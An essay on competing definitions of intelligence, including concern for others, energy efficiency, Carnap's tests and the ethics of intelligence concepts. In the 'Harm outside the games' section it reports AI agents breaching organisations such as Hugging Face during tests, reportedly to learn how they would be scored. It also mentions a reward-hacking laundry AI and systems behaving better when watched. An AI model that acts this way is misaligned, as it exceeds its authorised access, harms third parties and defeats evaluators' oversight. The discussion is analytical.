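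Telling models to care about everyone doesn't always stop them from claiming too much of a shared resource. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), copies of GPT-4.1 Mini had instructions to maximize total welfare while sharing a limited resource. Without a cap on requests, they claimed far more than they needed, with an average overclaim ratio of 0.64. A visible cap reduced the ratio to 0.07, and adding a rule to request only what they needed reduced it to zero. The researchers didn't plan these comparisons in advance, so they are tentative, but the pattern resembles one in human groups, where binding votes protected a shared pool better than individual restraint did.

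This sensitivity is a problem for definitions that make concern part of intelligence, because under them GPT-4o becomes less intelligent when someone adds a sentence telling it to ignore the others, and recovers when they delete it. People's behaviour also depends on instructions, as when a manager tells an employee to dump solvent, but people usually bring some values of their own to the job. Researchers could look for something similar in a model by testing whether it leaves fish for others under many different descriptions of the task, including ones that encourage greed.

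### Harm outside the games

In 2026, highly capable agents also affected real organisations without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, according to OpenAI and an August report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR thought the agents did this mainly to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

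The skills that earn AI agents high scores on tests of ability also make it possible for them to violate other people's property, so a high score doesn't show that an agent will respect it. To find out, testers have to give agents opportunities to harm others and observe what they do, preferably in a setting where no real harm can result.

The breaches alone don't show whether the agents lacked knowledge or concern. An agent that believed an outside computer was part of the exercise misunderstood its situation, while one that knew the computer belonged to somebody else and continued anyway lacked concern.

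The incidents also don't settle what "intelligence" should mean. People with either kind of definition could agree on every detail of what happened and on the need for better safeguards, but still disagree about whether to call the agents intelligent.

### Electricity and cost

An AI system can also affect the world through the resources it uses, whatever its task. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures include data centres that store email and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of this electricity use.

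*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) proposes measuring intelligence by dividing a system's accuracy on tasks by its power consumption. Suppose one system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly on 300 watts, and another answers 60 per cent correctly on 20 watts. The first scores 0.3 percentage points per watt and the second scores 3, so the second is ten times better by this measure, although it makes four times as many mistakes. The measure may be useful to someone choosing a model for a laptop, but few people would call the second system ten times as intelligent.

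Power is also the rate at which a system uses energy, not the total it uses. A 20-watt system that takes an hour over a task uses 20 watt-hours, while a 300-watt system that finishes it in a minute uses 5. Energy per completed task would be a better guide to waste.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) connects energy more closely to the definition of intelligence, because it treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. On that view, a system that wastes electricity uses a limited resource badly. Legg and Hutter's definition would leave electricity out unless it affected the reward, and Chollet's measure of efficiency is about how much information a system needs in order to learn, not how much power it uses.

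Money is another possible measure. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's puzzles, publishes the cost of each task alongside the score. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the original set of puzzles at a cost of $0.52 a task. Readers can then see whether a system succeeded cheaply or by using a huge amount of computing, without having to decide whether cheapness is part of intelligence.

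None of these metrics measures the damage a system does. *Intelligence per Watt* reports a 5.3-fold improvement in efficiency between 2023 and 2025, but if people used the systems for ten times as many similar tasks, total electricity use would still almost double. Two identical systems could also have the same accuracy, power consumption and price per task even if one ran on hydroelectricity and the other on coal. Unless the coal plant had to pay for its pollution, the price would leave out the harm to people who breathed the smoke. Efficiency also doesn't depend on what a task is for, so a system could score highly on intelligence per watt while working out the cheapest place to dump solvent.

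## How to choose between definitions

Nobody can prove that a definition of intelligence is true, so the choice depends on what people want to use the word for, such as stating scientific laws, comparing applicants or warning the public about a dangerous machine.

### Carnap's four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem with the word "probability" around 1950. He described the task as explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. He thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement was right or wrong, only whether it was more satisfactory than the alternatives. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four tests to intelligence:

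- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are clear and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps scientists to state many general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three tests allow.

Carnap's example was the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales and seals until zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that left them out. The new concept was less similar to ordinary use, but it was more fruitful because the remaining animals have much more in common. A definition still needs some similarity to ordinary use, though. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it wouldn't match what people mean by the word.

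The table applies the four tests to some of the main definitions in the dispute.

| Definition | Similarity to ordinary use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals | Good for cleverness, poor for the social qualities many people mention | High on paper, but nobody can compute the exact score | High in AI theory, lower for comparing people with machines | One sentence, but infinitely many environments |
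| General factor, g | Good for people at school or work, poor for animals and machines | High for a given set of tests | High: it predicts grades, job performance and health | One number from many tests |
| Adaptive intelligence | Good where people link intelligence with responsibility, poor for the clever polluter | Low, because judges must agree on a common good | Mostly unknown, for lack of data | Several skills plus ethical values |
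| Cognitive light cone | Poor, because an incompetent agent can have a huge goal | Low, because there is no standard way to measure the cone | Suggests ideas about cells and cancer, but few laws so far | One picture, plus a second cone for what the agent can reach |

Goal achievement and g do best on exactness and fruitfulness. g leads partly because psychologists have had more than a century to compare it with other things. If a test of adaptive intelligence predicted who buys a less polluting car, and IQ didn't, adaptive intelligence would become more fruitful without any change to its definition. Making its definition more exact would be harder.

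Chen adds that a good definition shouldn't be seriously deficient on any of the four tests. By that rule, adaptive intelligence and the light cone both fail at present, but so does g if the definition has to cover bees and chess programs. Carnap gave no formula for weighing the tests against each other, so a school psychologist and a robot designer could agree on every entry in the table and still choose different definitions.

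Carnap's treatment of probability may be more useful here than his tests. He concluded that scholars were using one word for two ideas, how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He labelled them probability₁ and probability₂, and thought no broader concept covered both. The two sides in the dispute over intelligence may likewise be describing different things, the ability to reach goals and the use of that ability for good ends. The parallel is imperfect because the second idea includes much of the first, whereas neither of Carnap's ideas includes the other.

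Some philosophers prefer to start from examples. A reader's comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) quotes an article that works out the idea of general intelligence from real and imaginary cases, such as Einstein, aliens and oracles. The commenter doubts that human intelligence has a single coherent definition, and compares it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of the word "game". The two sides of this dispute agree about Einstein, so the method can help only if the examples include one they disagree about, such as the employee who knows that the fish will die.

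### Prediction and benefit

Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. He reaches this definition by finding faults in six others. For example, he says that defining intelligence as adaptation would include bacteria, and that defining it as efficient learning would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, because children learn some things faster than adults. Defining it as prediction alone is better, but would still include a weather-forecasting system and someone who correctly predicts rain but leaves the umbrella at home.

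He therefore adds benefit, which he thinks depends on coming up with possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Suppose two people predict a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Chen counts the second person as more intelligent, although both made the same prediction. (Aristotle told a similar story about the philosopher Thales.)

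Chen also rejects defining intelligence as getting the most reward, partly because he thinks this favours greedy agents that take as much reward as they can at every step. That may be true of some versions of this definition, but not of Legg and Hutter's, which counts reward over an agent's whole future.

The owner of the olive presses gained, but the farmers who paid high rents may have lost. Chen lets the agent's own values decide whether a result is beneficial, so a person who values their family, religion or country above themselves can act intelligently by accepting harm to themselves for its sake. The definition allows for concern for others but doesn't require it. A fishing company benefits when the villagers eat if it values their welfare, but if it values only money, it benefits from selling the last fish. Chen's definition is goal-directed and emphasizes foresight more than most.

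At one point Chen seems to require more than this. He imagines an AI that earns a reward for washing clothes and dirties clean ones so that it can wash them again. He says ignoring everything except the reward is not what people mean by intelligence. But if the machine values washing, it has predicted the future correctly and benefited. To exclude it, Chen would have to require that the clothes' owner benefit too, and he would then need a rule about whose benefit counts.

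He proposes testing people and machines in simulated worlds. A laundry robot, for instance, would say when it expected to hang out the clothes and bring them in, and the testers would check how wet the clothes were at the end. Recording the prediction and the result separately is a good idea. Testers could also record how much detergent reached the river, but Chen's definition gives them no reason to unless the robot cares about the river.

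### A word for judging performance

The search for the right definition may rest on a mistake. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think without thinking intelligently, and to call their thinking intelligent is to judge how well they think. Scientists can investigate how memory or reasoning works, but Crane doesn't think intelligence has a hidden nature for them to discover.

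One of Crane's examples is emotional intelligence. Someone may be poor at mathematics but very good at understanding what motivates other people, and whether we call them intelligent depends on the context. Crane describes the use of "intelligence" to mean performance on IQ tests as a "narrow stipulation". Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* similarly compares intelligence to beauty and describes it as a quick way for people to notice traits they value in each other.

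If Crane is right, Legg and Hutter have proposed a way to use the word "intelligence" and have not discovered what intelligence is. Sternberg also can't say that IQ testers missed the real nature of intelligence, because it doesn't have one. The fact that the word is evaluative doesn't prove him right either. People can admire the skill in a forged banknote without approving of forgery, and they might similarly call the employee's chemistry intelligent and the decision to use it wicked. Someone else might reasonably say that poisoning a river was stupid. Crane's view allows for both judgements in different contexts.

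Crane also denies that there is a single scale with a brilliant philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and he concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence. This conclusion goes too far, because a machine can outrank a person without a single scale. Suppose testers score planning and social insight from 0 to 10. A machine that gets 9 and 8 outranks a person who gets 3 and 2, however the two skills are weighted. A single scale is necessary only when each candidate is better at something. If one gets 9 and 2 and the other gets 4 and 8, the first ranks higher only if planning has more than about 55 per cent of the weight. A machine that was better than people at nearly every mental task would deserve a special name, even if nobody could say how many times more intelligent it was.

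Crane's doubts are more damaging to claims about amounts of intelligence. According to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This would mean every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The newsletter objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also warns against judging a machine by one kind of task, since neither an excellent IQ score nor a few odd errors can establish whether it has broad abilities.

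### Facts mixed with values

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something, as "cruel" does. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) say intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being. Drawing on work by Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, among others, they argue that anyone who measures a thick concept relies on ethical values to decide what to include.

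Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, uses the term "mixed claims" for scientific claims in which at least one of the things measured depends on a value judgement. One example is "long commutes reduce well-being". Researchers can find out whether commuters are tired or cheerful, but somebody has to decide whether well-being means feeling cheerful or having the life one wants. A long commute might make people less cheerful but bring them closer to the life they want, if it lets them afford a house their family loves.

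"School makes children more intelligent" is also a mixed claim. It may be true if intelligence means the ability that IQ tests measure, since schooling can raise test scores. If intelligence includes concern for later generations, researchers would need different evidence, and the claim might be false.

Alexandrova thinks scientists can keep making such claims, but she wants them to state their value judgements, check whether people dispute them, and consult those the research will affect. In its description of a project on values in the science of intelligence, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence similarly calls for clarity about what counts as harm or benefit.

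Researchers can state their values without making their measurements arbitrary. Suppose they say they will judge an agent by how much fish it leaves for a village, and they measure 12 tonnes. Someone who thinks they should have counted the herons can object to that choice and still accept the figure. Researchers can also try several weightings. If one agent does better than another whether the village's fish get 10 or 90 per cent of the weight, people who disagree about how much the village should count can agree on the ranking. If the ranking reverses at 55 per cent, the researchers should report that.

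### What the word does to people

Carnap's tests concern how useful a concept is to science, but people also have other reasons for using a concept. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz proposes judging concepts by the reasons we have for adopting, keeping or abandoning them. For a word as influential as "intelligence", those reasons could include its effects on the people it describes.

Some of these effects have been terrible. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that people have long used ideas of mental superiority to justify power over others. Aristotle thought that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and European colonisers later used this argument. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who published a revision of Binet's test in 1916, expected research to reveal enormous racial differences in intelligence. Psychologists tested 1.75 million American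 army recruits during the First World War, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank supposed races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

Cave also says that colonial powers saw the conquest of nature as the purpose of technology, and their success at it as proof of superior intellect. A people who cleared a forest could therefore seem more intelligent than a people who lived in it. Sternberg opposes a similar attitude.

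Cave suspects that the old association between intelligence and mastery still affects hopes for AI. He mentions the AI researcher Demis Hassabis's aim to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave worries that such hopes may distract people from the need to consume less. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) considers the bolder claim that people should accept worse climate change for now to build a superintelligence that will fix it. The paper concludes that there is too little reason to expect such a machine soon to justify the risk. The definition matters here too, because a machine could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense without having the goal of fixing the climate.

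Cave doesn't claim that this history discredits all intelligence testing, and he doesn't want to abandon the word. The history also doesn't clearly favour a more moral definition. Cave cites a Victorian clergyman, Frederic Farrar, who dismissed some peoples as having added nothing to the world's knowledge, arts, sciences, manufactures or morals. Colonisers already ranked people partly by their supposed goodness, and a single word for brains and virtue might have made such ranking even easier.

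Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgments in more recent definitions, those of artificial general intelligence. They note that Morris and colleagues ranked AI systems by level to provide a common language for comparing them, but also decided that the tasks should reflect what people value besides money, and left out physical tasks without explaining why. Other proposals reflect different values. To pass one test, a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another test requires it to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

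The choice of definition can influence what companies build, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to take part in making it. They accept values in a definition if people can see and debate them. However, their argument gives only limited support to including concern for ecological and long-term consequences. A test can reflect many values without including that concern. For example, a machine could pass a test of making a million dollars by polluting a river. The public might also decide that they mostly want machines to do useful tasks, such as making coffee.

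Vallor (2024), a philosopher, objects in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* to what narrow definitions of intelligence leave out. At a 2023 conference, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster. She fears that calling machines "superhuman" makes people lose sight of what they value in being human.

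Vallor's worry is reasonable because many people treat intelligence as the thing that makes humans special. A defender of the word could answer that nobody thinks less of people because a forklift has superhuman strength, but few people treat strength that way. One solution would be to include empathy in the definition of intelligence. Another would be to stop treating intelligence as the measure of a person's worth, which would also have helped the people in Cave's history. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary as saying that intelligence tests don't measure wisdom, altruism or many other things we value.

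### The risks of a moral definition

If the definition of intelligence includes good values, people can call their opponents stupid for having different values. Suppose two engineers agree about the effects of a nuclear power station. One opposes it because the waste will stay dangerous for thousands of years, and the other supports it because it will replace a coal plant whose smoke is killing people now. They differ only over how much weight to give each harm, and they would have less reason to discuss that if one could dismiss the other as unintelligent.

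A moral definition can also make a dangerous agent sound harmless. If a newspaper reported that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had low intelligence, many readers would imagine clumsy machines. Other narrow requirements can cause the same misunderstanding. Chen concludes that AI agents now in wide commercial use aren't intelligent, partly because they don't make predictions without an outside prompt. A company reassured by that conclusion could be badly prepared for an attack by such an agent.

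Another difficulty is that judges need to agree on what is good and how far ahead to look. A dam, for example, might provide $10 million worth of electricity a year for 60 years, then produce nothing and cost $4 million a year to keep safe.

| Years counted | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| 60 | $600 million |
| 100 | $440 million |
| 210 | $0 |
| 300 | −$360 million |

If intelligence requires a good result for others, a judge who counts the dam's effects over 100 years would call its engineer intelligent, but one who counts them over 300 years would not. Discounting the later costs would change the verdict again. The table also leaves out the salmon that can no longer swim upstream, and people disagree about how much salmon matter.

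Sternberg could reply that doctors have similar problems with the concept of health, and they manage because nearly everyone agrees that death is bad. Nearly everyone also agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a definition that counted only enormous disasters against intelligence would require much less agreement about values. But it wouldn't apply to the employee and the river, or to most other decisions people make.

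### One word, two words or a fuller report

The simplest remedy is to broaden the word "intelligence" to include concern for ecological and long-term consequences. This would give that concern some of the prestige intelligence already has, so schools and companies might take it more seriously. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, say that AI safety seems to require treating general intelligence and moral reasoning as a package. Designers can sensibly aim for both without giving them the same name, and a single name would make it harder to say which one had failed.

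A second remedy is to use "intelligence" for the ability and another word, such as "wisdom" or "concern", for what guides it. This is consistent with Gardner's wish to keep morality out of intelligence. According to City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, the philosopher Bai Tongdong makes a similar distinction between being good at a task and deciding which tasks are worthwhile. For example, the program AlphaGo mastered Go without judging whether the game was worth playing.

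Bai suggests something like a "Mencian test", after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, of whether an AI can recognise suffering and respond with compassion. He also asks whether a perfect response would demonstrate moral intelligence or only a convincing simulation of it. Someone who mainly wants to know whether the fish will survive may only need the AI to behave well when doing so requires a sacrifice and nobody seems to be watching.

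The disadvantage of using separate words for intelligence and concern for consequences is that people may admire one and ignore the other. For example, a company can advertise its system's intelligence and mention the system's lack of concern only in an appendix.

A third remedy is to report a score together with the agent's goal, the period the test covered and the effects on everyone else involved. If a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, readers need to know which goal it had. Suppose three systems fish for an owner on a lake that a village also uses, and each has orders to catch as much as it can over 20 years.

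| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, as a share of the most possible | 96% | 80% | 40% |
| Average error in predicting the village's catch | 3% | 3% | 45% |
| Share of the village's usual catch that remains | 0% | 90% | 56% |

A and B predict the effects on the village equally well, but only B leaves the villagers much to eat. This suggests that B is concerned for them, though its owner may see its behaviour as disobedience. C does less damage than A, probably because it is bad at fishing. A single score that averaged the first and last rows would give A and C 48 per cent each, which would hide the fact that A can empty a lake while C can barely run a boat.

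This kind of report takes longer to read, and journalists will probably quote one figure from it. Testers also have to decide who counts as affected, and may forget someone downstream. A system that recognises that it is being tested might behave better than it would with a real lake.

The report would also suit machines better than children. If System A does badly, its developers can retrain it before anyone uses it on a real lake. A child who gets a low official score for concern at age nine may have to live with it for years, even if the child was only having a bad week.
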